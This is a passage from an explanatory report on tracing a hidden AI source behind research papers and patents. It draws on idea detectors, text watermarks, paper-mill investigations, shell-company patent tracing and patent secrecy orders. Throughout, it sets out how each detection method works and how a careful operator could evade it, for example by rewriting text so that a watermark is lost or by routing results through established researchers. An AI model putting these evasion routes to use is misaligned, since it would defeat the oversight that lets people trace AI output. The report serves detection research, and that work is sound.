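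If unconnected teams polished their papers with the same public model, those papers might also cluster more tightly than papers linked only by an AI's mathematics. No published study appears to have tested whether clustering can find an unknown model behind research papers. A fair test would treat one model as unknown, have experts rewrite its results, and mix those rewrites with papers that other teams had polished with public models.

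### Whether ideas stay recognisable

Since rewriting removes style, some researchers have looked for traces of AI in the ideas themselves. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) drew on 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers had language models extract the problem each paper addressed, then had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose their own solutions, so that every problem had both a human idea and an AI idea.

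To keep writing style from revealing the answer, the researchers first had the same model summarise both ideas in three paragraphs. In four more stages, models repeatedly paraphrased the summaries, in styles that included technical detail and simple language for non-experts. By the fifth stage, detection had fallen by 25.4 percentage points on average. The best classifier's F1 score fell from 92 out of 100 to 63, while guessing would give about 50. Simplifying an idea for non-experts reduced detection the most.

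Even the first-stage result may depend a lot on vocabulary. Words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" were strongly associated with the AI ideas, and a simple classifier scored 77. If the classifiers had been recognising ideas, paraphrases that kept the meaning should have affected their scores less. But repeated summarising and simplifying can also remove the substance of an idea, so the test can't fully separate recognising ideas from recognising vocabulary. The models that produced the ideas date from early 2025 or before, and outside authors would have no reason to simplify a result for non-experts before publishing it.

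A newer detector does better by ignoring the wording from the start. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) converted about a million web documents into outlines of what each part does and what it is about. Another model then paraphrased the outlines to remove traces of the original wording. The detector learned to tell from an outline alone whether a human or an AI wrote the document.

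Their test resembled a situation in which outside authors work for a hidden source. Seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 short stories in their own words from outlines of AI-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories as based on AI ideas, while Pangram, which analyzes wording, flagged 8%. In the opposite case, AI had written abstracts based on human ones from Karr and colleagues' collection, and IdeaLens flagged 8.2% while Pangram flagged 96.4%. An investigator could use IdeaLens to set aside many papers in which AI had helped only with the writing.

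But the story writers followed a complete outline, whereas experts who receive a proof can reorder it, replace parts of it and connect it to other work. IdeaLens tends to classify ideas as human when they come with specific sources or a discussion of drawbacks and open problems, which experts normally add to a paper anyway.

Work on research proposals has had more modest results. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) used a classifier to predict from the proposed methods whether a person had worked with an AI or with another person, and found the difference "detectable but far from reliably identifiable". *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that the source of an insight can remain detectable after the obvious signs of authorship are gone.

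All these tests check whether an idea came from AI, but none identifies which AI. A perfect idea detector would flag at least the 35% of preprints in De Bie's sample that disclosed AI help with the mathematics, so a flag would raise the odds of a hidden source at most about threefold.

### Watermarks

A company can also deliberately embed a mark in its model's text and check for it with a key. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mark a watermark. A watermark has to be there from the beginning, but it can give much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, which gives only a probable match.

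The basic method relies on the fact that a model usually has several good choices for its next token. Before each choice, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In ordinary text about half would be green. With G green tokens out of T, the score is

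z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and an unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 130 million times.

Rewriting weakens the watermark. Suppose an editor leaves a quarter of the neighbouring token pairs intact. About 110 of the 200 tokens would then be green and z would fall to 1.4, a score that about one in thirteen unmarked texts would reach. A longer text can compensate for this. In a paper of 8,000 tokens with the same share intact, about 4,400 would be green and z would be 8.9. But if experts write an entirely new text, the watermark will be lost however long the paper is. A watermark is also hard to embed in formulas and formal proofs, where often only one token is correct.

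Google uses Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini. It chooses each token through a tournament instead of dividing the vocabulary in two. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, and the key and the preceding tokens determine a set of random-looking scores for each one. The candidates compete in pairs over several rounds, with the higher score winning each time, and the final winner goes into the text. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance.

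The operator of a hidden source could leave the watermark off. If it kept the watermark for its own use, outsiders would need the key or access to a detector to check for it. If every customer's output carried the same mark, the mark would identify only the model. Identifying the customer would require a separate mark for each one or a search of the company's logs.

Watermarks on public models could be more useful to an investigator. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, Anthropic has described an invisible text mark for future versions of Claude. If companies let investigators check papers for such marks, the investigators could find unconnected groups that had used the same public model and measure how similar their papers were. Those groups would provide the control group that a linkage test needs. A mark would not rule out a hidden source for any particular paper,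 since people working for that source could also use a public model to polish their prose.

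## Paper mills: how investigators found common producers

Investigators have traced hundreds of papers by unconnected authors to single paper mills, businesses that make fake or low-quality papers and sell places on the author list. A mill's customers put their names on work that someone else supplied, as outside authors working for a hidden source would. But mills are often careless, and investigators have relied heavily on that.

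### The tadpole mill

Elisabeth Bik, who investigates faked scientific images, reported in *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (Science Integrity Digest, February 2020) that four volunteers had linked more than 400 biomedical papers to one source. Many of the authors worked at Chinese hospitals, and Bik explained that medical students in China needed a publication to qualify as doctors.

The best evidence came from Western blots, images in which proteins appear as dark bands on a pale background. Real blots usually have smudges and stains. In the suspect papers, the bands were clean, evenly spaced and shaped like tadpoles, and the background was the same in papers from different hospitals. The fine pattern of a background is accidental, so two laboratories running the same experiment would not get the same one. A repeated background is therefore very hard to explain unless the images came from a shared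 original.

The papers also had similar grey bar charts and titles that followed one template. Bik warned that neither was necessarily a problem, and a reader noted that the charts looked like the default output of GraphPad Prism, a commercial graphing program. A common tool can make unconnected papers look alike, just as a public AI model can. Another reader found a similar-looking paper in about five minutes. Someone replied on the blog that it might come from the same software but not from the mill, which would make it a useful control.

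The author lists made it less likely that laboratories had simply reused their own pictures by mistake, since those papers would normally have some authors in common. Jining No. 1 People's Hospital had 101 of the papers, from departments as different as paediatrics and vascular surgery, with little overlap between the authors.

Others had noticed the same papers. Jana Christopher, an image analyst, described similar blots in 12 manuscripts in 2018. In the week of Bik's post, Christopher and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne published an analysis of 17 papers from the set. Peer reviewers had missed the pattern because each normally saw only one paper. Later searches raised the total to almost 600, according to For Better Science (2021).

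Byrne first became suspicious because of the subject of some papers, not their images. According to *Detection or Deception* (Gerhard, 2024), Byrne noticed in 2015 that several groups had recently linked cancer to a gene Byrne had cloned in the 1990s. Hardly anyone had been interested in the gene for years. The papers also contained wrong genetic sequences, and the experiments depended entirely on those sequences. An expert might notice an odd run of breakthroughs in the same way, but if the results were correct, there would be no such mistakes to confirm the suspicion.

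### Testing a cluster against chance

Spotting similar papers by eye does not show how surprising the similarities are. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this with a network in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*. Each point was a paper, and they linked two papers if users of PubPeer, a site for comments on published research, had reported the same image in both. They kept 2,213 papers with 4,188 links, in 20 separate groups, the largest of which had 622 papers. A chain of links can join two papers that have no image in common, so they used a statistical method to divide the groups into modules of closely linked papers.

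A reported copy of an image is a much more specific link than a resemblance in style, so false links among the many pairs are less of a problem here. But unconnected authors could have stolen pictures from the same old papers. Richardson and colleagues reasoned that a mill working in batches would also publish each batch at about the same time and with few publishers. They measured this with Shannon entropy,

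H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a module's papers that appeared in year i. H is 0 if they all appeared in one year, and 3 if they were spread evenly over eight years. To see what chance would produce, an analyst can shuffle the publication years among all the papers many times and count how often a module's H is as low as the real one. In nearly all modules, both the years and the publishers were far more concentrated than chance would explain.

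That rules out random scatter, but it doesn't prove that each module had one producer. Papers on a fashionable topic also cluster in time, and stolen pictures may end up together in journals that don't check images. Richardson and colleagues call the pattern consistent with mills, and say they can't always tell a business from an informal circle of colleagues. They also began by discarding every group of fewer than 30 papers, so they would have missed a group of 20 from a hidden AI, however closely the papers were linked.

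The same team looked for editors whose accepted papers were retracted unusually often at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 papers and retracted 702 of them, or about one in 400. At that rate, an editor who accepted 50 papers would have about a 0.03% chance of having three or more retracted. But PLOS ONE had 18,329 editors, and if each had accepted 50 papers, about five would have had three or more retracted by chance. Richardson and colleagues adjusted for the number of editors they tested, so only about 5% of the editors they flagged should have been flagged by chance. They also allowed for changes in the retraction rate from year to year.

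They flagged 45 editors in all, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of its retracted papers. Part of this contrast arises because retractions were one of the reasons for flagging an editor. Who edited whose work is better evidence of coordination. Between 2020 and 2023, one group of editors from institutions in four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices. Outsiders could discover this only because the journal publishes its editors' names.

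Richardson and colleagues also combined experts' lists of suspected mill papers into a collection of 32,786. They estimated that the number of such papers published each year doubles every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. But the lists include only papers that people looked for and found, and the researchers acknowledge that more searching could explain some of the increase.

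### Co-authors who meet only once

A mill can stop reusing images, but it still has to sell authorship places to strangers. In *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, Porter and McIntosh (2024) looked for the co-authorship pattern these sales leave. People who buy places on the same paper have usually never worked together and are unlikely to publish together again, so a frequent buyer has many co-authors who have no other connection with one another.

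The clustering coefficient measures this. It is the share of possible pairs among a researcher's co-authors who have published together. Suppose someone buys a place on three papers, each with four other authors. The 12 co-authors form 66 possible pairs, but only the six pairs within each paper have published together, so the coefficient is 18/66, or about 27%. It would be much higher for someone in a research group whose members keep publishing with one another.

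Porter and McIntosh combined this measure with other signs, such as a short publishing career with many papers. The researchers they identified were connected to 37% of the papers that other tools had flagged for suspicious wording or references. Because those tools don't use co-authorship, the overlap is some evidence that both approaches find real mill papers. But some researchers who fit the pattern may be innocent, such as a young statistician who works with many unconnected teams, or an honest researcher who doesn't know that the lead author has sold a place on their joint paper.

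The method would probably fail to detect a hidden source. Porter and McIntosh argue that a mill could disguise its network only with elaborate social arrangements or very large payments to established academics, which might put it out of business. A large AI company could afford such payments. It could also give each result to an existing research group, whose co-authorship network would look normal because its members really work together.

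### A language model trained on retracted papers

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a study in the medical journal BMJ, looked for mill papers by their wording. The researchers suspected that mills used templates for titles and abstracts. They took 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database attributed to mills, and 2,202 controls they presumed were genuine. They used most of these papers to train BERT, an older and fairly small language model. BERT scored each sentence separately, and the average score determined whether a paper was flagged.

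They tested the model on 551 of the papers they had held back and on 6,194 others. About half of those 6,194 were suspected mill papers from lists kept by image investigators.

| Test papers | Correct overall | Mill papers caught | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the Retraction Watch set | 91% | 87% | 4% |
| Image investigators' lists and new controls | 93% | 87% | 1% |

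Scancar and colleagues then applied the model to 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The share passed 10% in 2022 even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers really came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong. But with the error rates from the first test, the model would then have flagged nearly 13% of papers, not 9.87%. Given the 9.87% figure, those rates imply that about 7% of papers came from mills and 41% of the flags were wrong. The rates from the second test imply that about 10% came from mills and only 8% of the flags were wrong. A small difference in how often the model flags genuine papers therefore greatly changes the share of flags that are wrong.

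Both calculations also assume that the controls represent ordinary genuine papers. Most of the controls came from four leading journals, Nordic institutions or highly cited Taiwanese research. An honest but routine paper from a provincial hospital might look more like a mill paper than any of these.

The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues considered whether it had simply learned to recognise Chinese authors' English. They were partly reassured because China accounted for 90% of the mill papers the model missed, but only 47% of all the papers in the tests. However, about half of the test papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so China's share of the mill papers must have been close to 90%. Its share of the missed papers was therefore about what one would expect, and doesn't settle the question.

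A flag can have other causes. A mill may have copied an honest paper, or an honest author may have imitated a mill paper without knowing what it was. Three journals already use the model to screen submissions, but they never reject a paper on a flag alone. They also don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn which wording to avoid.

This method needs many known examples to learn from, which nobody has for a hidden source. It also detects only a resemblance to mill papers in general, so two flagged papers may come from different mills.

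### Authors who do not exist

Some AI-written papers list authors that a model invented. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked public models from three companies to make up experts, using 30 prompts for each type of request. When asked for one expert, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez about two thirds of the time. When asked for two, it paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to use Aris Thorne, and OpenAI's models tended to use Elara Voss. These tendencies changed between versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced the Vasquez and Chen pair.

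Brzozowski and Chung then searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for papers attributed to two journals that don't exist. They found 1,655 records. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 records, although they had not searched for that name. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of their identifiers were created in March or April 2026, according to dates recorded automatically by the service that registers them.

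That August, Maiberg (2026) drew wider attention to the study in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* and added more examples. A company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work had listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. A false rumour on Facebook quoted an executive director of the same name. There is no sign that the same people were behind these examples and the Zenodo records. A model tends to generate the name, so any of its users can end up with it.

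The rest of the evidence suggests a single operation on Zenodo: the same two fake journals, the same false dating, and about 25 uploads a day for two months. One paper on the academic site ResearchGate lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne, names typical of two different companies' models. Sorting papers by their invented names could therefore split one operator's work in two.

Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names are spreading across the internet and into the training data of other companies' models, which could make them a less specific clue. The study also covered only public models, and a hidden source that gives its results to real researchers doesn't need to invent names.

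### What a careful source would avoid

Mills reuse material because it is cheap, and they work in bulk because they earn money on each authorship slot they sell. Their errors survive because few customers or editors check the work. A source that produces a few correct and varied results need not do any of this.

When unrelated papers contain the same blot, at least one of them misdescribes its experiment, so the match is also evidence of wrongdoing, unlike a technique shared by two correct proofs.

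Mills have become harder to catch. Gerhard describes how older ones disguised plagiarism with software that turned "breast cancer" into "bosom disease". A search for such phrases exposed many papers, but chatbots can now rewrite text without them. In *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) describe a Russian mill that learned the researchers were monitoring its website and responded by adding 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on published papers. The researchers recognised the fakes because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

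Even outright errors are becoming less useful as clues. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. A false reference therefore suggests careless use of AI, which is common well beyond paper mills. A careful operator could also easily check every reference before publication.

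### Submission records and payments

The best reply to these objections is that every operation has to get its papers into journals. Someone must create accounts, answer editors, suggest reviewers and pay any fees. Publishers' records of these steps can link papers whose contents have nothing in common.

*Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) describes an investigation that began with one article. Frontiers, a large publisher, prints the names of its reviewers, and a reader noticed that one of the article's reviewers might have had a conflict of interest. Staff then examined the authors' previous submissions, publications and co-authors. They found a network of about 35 people and decided to retract 122 articles. They also identified more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers that needed further checking.

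Investigators identified one of Europe's largest mills through email addresses and call it Tanu.pro, after one of its internet domains. According to Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, the mill created special addresses for submitting papers, often with a country domain that didn't match the author's affiliation. Starting from known addresses, they found more than 60 suspicious domains, then searched for papers that used them. They found 1,517 papers in 380 journals, by more than 4,500 authors from 46 countries. That is an average of four papers per journal, too few for most editors to notice a pattern.

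These records linked the papers and led to a possible operator. Holistic News' *1500 Papers, 46 Countries. A Ukrainian Paper Mill Has Been Exposed* reports that one company, founded in Kyiv in 2016, owned all the domains. The company denies the accusations. Comparing the papers' wording could not have revealed a company's name.

In a sample of 77 Tanu.pro articles published by Springer Nature, where Kleiner works, 20 could not be retracted under current guidelines because there was too little evidence beyond the suspicious email address. Abalkina and Kleiner propose new grounds for retraction, such as "undisclosed third-party submission". A similar rule for undisclosed third-party research would give journals a reason to act against a hidden source's paper even if every result in it was correct.

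Authors in the sample were also more likely to hold senior posts, such as professor or department head, than those in a matched control group (44% compared with 30%). Porter and McIntosh had expected most buyers to be early in their careers. Customers evidently differ between mills, so a profile based on one mill may miss the customers of another.

Investigators can also link papers to mills through sales adverts. *BuyTheBy* contains 18,710 adverts from seven mills, and the median price of a first author's place was $788. In an earlier study of one Russian mill, Abalkina (2021) compared 1,009 offers with published work and found at least 434 papers potentially linked to the mill. The evidence included matching titles, similar abstracts and the number of places for sale. Bank records of the payments would be stronger evidence, but outside investigators don't normally have them.

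A hidden source could avoid leaving most of these trails by working through established researchers, who would submit from their own university accounts and pay fees from their own grants. A publisher would see twenty ordinary submissions. The evidence connecting them would be in earlier contracts, messages and payments between the company and the researchers. An oversight body would need legal power to obtain those records and a reason to ask for them. Frontiers started its investigation from a reader's complaint, but readers would have little reason to complain about a correct theorem.

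Publishers' records would be more useful against an operator that handled submissions itself or had one office write the papers for many groups. A single publisher might not see enough of the pattern, so publishers would have to combine their data, as they have done before. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, in which 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal.

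### The mills nobody has caught

All these successes involve mills that somebody noticed. Bik said that the tadpole papers had been relatively easy to find and that mills with more varied layouts might have produced thousands more. The BMJ model's 87% detection rate was likewise measured on mill papers that people had already identified. Investigators can't tell what share of all mill papers they find, because nobody knows how many there are.

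Adverts partly solve this problem, because they can identify a mill's papers whether or not the papers look suspicious. Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* reports that journalists at Nature checked more than 600 of the adverts, for about 400 articles. They found 53 published papers with matching titles, of which journals had retracted only five, or about 9%. The share detected could be higher, because publishers may have suspected some of the others or still be investigating them. Running the existing detectors on all 53 would give a better estimate.

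Even that estimate would probably be too high for mills in general. Some mills change a paper's title after advertising it, to protect their customers, so a search by title finds the less careful mills. It also misses any mill that recruits customers privately, which is presumably how a hidden AI would recruit its authors.

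## Intellectual Ventures: finding one owner behind many patents

Patents leave more records than scientific papers do, because somebody has to register, buy and defend each one. *The Giants Among Us* (Ewing and Feldman, 2012) used these records to trace 1,276 shell companies and related entities that appeared to belong to one firm, Intellectual Ventures. (A shell company exists mainly on paper, to hold assets for someone else.) In May 2011 these companies held about 8,000 US patents and 3,000 pending applications.

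Nathan Myhrvold and Edward Jung, who had held senior posts at Microsoft, founded Intellectual Ventures in 2000. The firm raised at least $5 billion, bought patents in fields from computing to nanotechnology, and earned money by licensing them. It admitted using shell companies but did not publish their names or number. Strict confidentiality agreements bound the companies that dealt with it.

### From fifty known shells to more than a thousand

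Ewing and Feldman were looking for shell companies belonging to Intellectual Ventures. They started with about 50 suspected shells that a trade magazine had named in 2006, and looked up their state registrations to see what they had in common. All were limited liability companies, mostly registered in Delaware or Nevada. Nevada also lists each company's manager. Three of the companies on the list, Poulsen Transmitter, Smeaton Pump and Twain Typesetting, had the same manager, Gigaloo LLC, which also managed seven other companies.

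They then checked all ten in the Patent Office's database of assignments, the documents that transfer a patent to a new owner. Nine had received patents in transactions recorded between 2004 and 2007. They found no sign of an office, staff or business for the companies they looked up online. Each new shell could lead to another manager and more companies, so they repeated the search several times.

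Companies can have similar records for ordinary reasons, so Ewing and Feldman also read the patent files. The buyer of a pending patent application has to file a signed power of attorney to take control of it. For example, they had found Creative Mines LLC because it shared a manager with a known shell company. One of its patent files contained Intellectual Ventures' office address in Bellevue, Washington. A co-founder of the firm had signed the power of attorney and added the phone number of an assistant there.

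| Record | Link between companies | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State registrations | Same registered-agent addresses | The three largest agency firms serve many unrelated companies |
| Nevada manager listings | Gigaloo managed three known shells and seven other companies | A management firm may have several clients |
| Registration dates | All ten companies managed by Algorythm LLC registered in Nevada on the same day | An agent may register companies for several clients at once |
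| Powers of attorney | One attorney signed for 139 shells | An outside lawyer may have several clients |
| Names and addresses in patent files | An Intellectual Ventures founder signed for Creative Mines | Hard to explain without a connection to the firm |

Ewing and Feldman consider the corporate clues and the patent-file clues "reasonably independent" of each other. That is true of a founder's signature but less true of an outside lawyer's. A law firm that set up companies for several clients could produce matching agents, dates and signatures, in which case the three matches would count as one clue.

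The research took four years and also drew on court cases, securities filings and press releases. Like the paper-mill investigators who traced email domains, Ewing and Feldman found an operator's name because the operator had to deal with an institution that kept records.

### What the records did not contain

A buyer doesn't have to record a patent purchase promptly, and Intellectual Ventures sometimes waited years. Ewing and Feldman found sellers who had publicly identified the patents they sold to the firm, but the database had no matching assignments. One purchase went unrecorded for 2,506 days, or almost seven years.

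Licences were even harder to trace. An exclusive licence can be worth nearly as much as ownership, but the licensee may never record it. The University of California, San Diego, reported agreements with five of the shells, and the US Navy disclosed licences to two, but none of these deals appeared in the patent records. Ewing and Feldman also did not search foreign company registers, and they had little doubt that more shells existed.

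Ewing and Feldman therefore estimated the rest. The 954 shells with recorded patents averaged 8.5 patents and 3.2 applications each. Another 242 had no patents on record. If those shells held as many on average, they would add 2,057 patents (242 × 8.5) and about 774 applications, bringing the United States total to roughly 10,000 patents and 3,700 applications. After allowing for foreign versions of the same inventions, they put the worldwide portfolio at 30,000 to 60,000 patents and applications.

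The assumption about the 242 shells may inflate the estimate, since some had probably not bought any patents yet. Intellectual Ventures reported about 35,000 "invention assets" in 2011, which is within the estimated range, but the firm did not define the term, so the figure only weakly supports the estimate.

Without a suspect, the search would have been much harder. An investigator could have grouped every patent-holding company in the country by manager, signature and registration date, but many of the groups would have had innocent explanations. Companies often use shells to keep the debts and legal risks of a business they buy from spreading to their other businesses. The investigator would also have had no list of 50 known shells to use as a guide to what the right group looked like.

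Even correctly grouping patents under one owner doesn't show where the inventions came from. Intellectual Ventures had bought its portfolio in more than 1,000 transactions. Small and medium-sized companies made up 36.5% of the sellers, individual inventors 25.7% and universities 5.3%. The portfolio was therefore not the work of a single laboratory, although the firm also filed about 500 applications a year of its own.

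A hidden AI might leave the opposite pattern, with one origin and many real owners. In 2010, Digimarc, a technology company, exclusively licensed 597 patents and 288 applications to Intellectual Ventures for $36 million and 20% of the licensing profits. This let Intellectual Ventures profit from patents it didn't own. The terms are public because Digimarc had to report them to securities regulators. An AI company could also profit from patents it didn't own by giving inventions to outside firms, which would patent them and pay it a share of the income. If all the firms were private, the public might never see the contracts.

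### Patents that cite the same work

When the owners really are separate, an investigator has to look for links in the patents themselves. Patent network analysis treats each patent as a point and connects related ones. The simplest link is a citation from one patent to another. Bibliographic coupling, which M. M. Kessler proposed for scientific papers in 1963, connects two documents that cite the same earlier work, even if neither cites the other.

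A common measure of the overlap divides the number of shared references by the number of different references in the two lists combined. If patent A cites 20 earlier works, patent B cites 25, and 9 appear in both lists, the overlap is

9 / (20 + 25 − 9) = 9 / 36 = 0.25.

How surprising this is depends on how many works the applicants had to choose from. If a narrow field has only 100 earlier patents worth citing and applicants choose among them at random, lists of 20 and 25 would share 20 × 25 / 100 = 5 references on average, and about one pair in 40 would share nine or more. On a shortlist of 200 patents with lists of this length, about 500 of the 19,900 pairs would share that many by chance. In a field with 1,000 patents worth citing, the average would be half a reference, and the chance of sharing nine would be less than one in a billion.

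Applicants cite the best-known patents in their field, so the citations of unconnected applicants overlap more than they would if chosen at random. An analyst can allow for this by giving rarely cited works more weight and by measuring the overlap between patents of the same type and year whose owners are known to be unconnected.

Patent examiners create false links too. They search for earlier inventions and add what they find to the citations. An examiner who handles many applications in one field may add the same familiar patents to several of them, even if the applicants had never read those patents. In *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (2006), Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found that examiners had added two thirds of the citations on the average US patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents.

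US patents mark which citations the examiner added, so an analyst can remove them. If examiners had added five of the nine shared references to both patents in the example, the remaining lists would have 15 and 20 references, with 4 in common. The overlap would fall to 4/31, or about 0.13.

Law firms cause a similar problem that is harder to correct. An attorney who has compiled a list of earlier work for one client may reuse much of it for another, and the patent won't show that the references were copied. A shared attorney may still be a useful clue, as it was with Intellectual Ventures, but an investigator shouldn't count the attorney and the references as two separate clues.

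Bibliographic coupling works well for grouping documents by subject. In *Co-citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation* (2010), Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans compared it with other methods on 2,153,769 biomedical articles. They judged each method partly by how well it grouped articles that acknowledged the same research grants. Bibliographic coupling did slightly better than co-citation, which links works that later authors cite together, and much better than direct citation.

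A shared grant is a kind of common origin, but researchers on one grant usually study one subject, so a method that recognised only subjects would also put their articles together. The test also used papers rather than patents, and nobody was trying to hide the connection. If a hidden AI produced twenty inventions in twenty fields, the patents might have no references in common. If all twenty were in one field, their references would overlap, but competing companies' patents would share many of the same references.

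### What patents reveal about AI

A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only humans can be inventors. In its February 2024 guidance, the USPTO used a test for joint human inventors to decide whether someone working with AI had contributed enough. Its November 2025 guidance applies the court's rule but drops that test for one person working with AI. Instead, the USPTO asks only whether that person conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind, clear enough that anyone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research.

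Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the underlying law did not change and that the Office mainly wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The November guidance was still in effect in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) explained it to patent practitioners in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*.

The test for conception would be hard to use to expose a hidden AI. It depends partly on whether the inventor can describe the invention in detail, and a competent engineer who had studied the AI's output could do that. The guidance also allows AI to generate ideas, without specifying how much it can contribute before the person no longer counts as having conceived the invention.

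This uncertainty gives applicants a reason to play down AI's role, because a patent could be invalid if a court decided that no human had conceived the invention. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' advice, recommends keeping logs of AI use in patent work in case of a later dispute. An oversight body that could demand these logs might learn a lot from them, but records kept for a company's defence would probably emphasise what people did.

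Applicants do not normally have to report AI use. The November guidance does not require it, and in April 2024 the Office said they had no general duty to disclose AI tools, although they must disclose anything material to whether an invention can be patented. If an application filed abroad names a person and an AI as joint inventors, the US version must list only the person, though anyone comparing the two could notice the difference.

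The wording of a patent is no better a guide. For *AutoSpec* (2025), patent experts reviewed descriptions of inventions drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The drafts often called the invention "crucial" or "critical", and were too conversational and promotional for a patent. But another system, trained on patents, wrote in a much more suitable style, so specialised software may remove these signs. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) had several models write abstracts for US patents granted in 2022 from each patent's first claim, the sentence that defines its legal scope. It found that modern models could write accurate abstracts in an appropriate style.

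These experiments test how well AI can draft patents, not how many applicants use it. The marker-word method that Holzwarth and colleagues used on biomedical papers could provide an estimate for patents, but it would need words chosen for patent prose and a reliable trend from before ChatGPT. Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026) reports that across 7.6 million US applications, the average description grew from about 7,600 words in 2005 to more than 13,000 by early 2025. The growth was smooth and began long before chatbots could draft a patent, so comparing only the first and last figures could wrongly suggest that AI caused it.

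Some companies also make their patents vague on purpose. *Patent Obfuscation* (2026) explains that unclear writing can protect an invention from competitors but also makes its value harder for lenders and investors to see. A company that needs outside money therefore has a reason to write clearly. A rich AI company or a state programme would have less reason to, and vague patents would give an investigator less to compare.

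Stanford patent scholar Lisa Ouellette wants patent offices to demand fuller descriptions and to grant patents only to people who have done real inventive work, according to the university's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). Fuller descriptions would make inventions easier to compare, but they would show who had supplied the idea only if applicants also had to describe how the invention came about.

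### Inventions that stay out of the public record

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing. If an operator filed an AI's invention in October 2026, it would usually become public in April 2028. An operator filing 500 applications a year, the rate Intellectual Ventures reported, would have about 750 unpublished at any time. US applicants who do not file abroad can keep an application secret until the patent office grants the patent. If the office never grants it, the public may never see the application.

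A company can also keep an invention as a trade secret and file nothing. Secrecy works better for a manufacturing process that competitors cannot observe than for a product they can buy and take apart. The data firm IFI Claims believes that some companies now rely more on trade secrets, according to *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026), which reports on the firm's annual count. The 100,000 patents, granted in 2025, are for AI technology, not for inventions made by AI, which could be in any field.

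Governments can stop publication too. The US Patent Office must issue a secrecy order when the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The Office doesn't publish the application or grant the patent while the order lasts. According to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible cases to the relevant agency. The current list is classified. A 1971 version includes chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

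The latest official count, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, is 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a February 2026 video by the patent attorney Hansen, gives a later figure of 6,543. These totals include orders that agencies have renewed year after year. New orders are rare compared with the 475,233 new patent applications that the Office's director, John Squires (2026), reported for fiscal year 2025.

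| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | New orders on private inventors | Total in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, with the Navy sponsoring 168 of them and the Air Force 113. A secret AI programme that began to produce military inventions might cause a jump like this, but so might stricter screening or a new group of defence contracts. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the figures don't include the inventions' subjects. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page, some orders restrict only exports and allow other disclosure for legitimate business, while others require full classification.

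The count misses any discovery that an agency keeps to itself. A state has little need to patent an invention it wants to use rather than sell, and the same is true of secret cryptography research.

### Should patent owners have to identify themselves?

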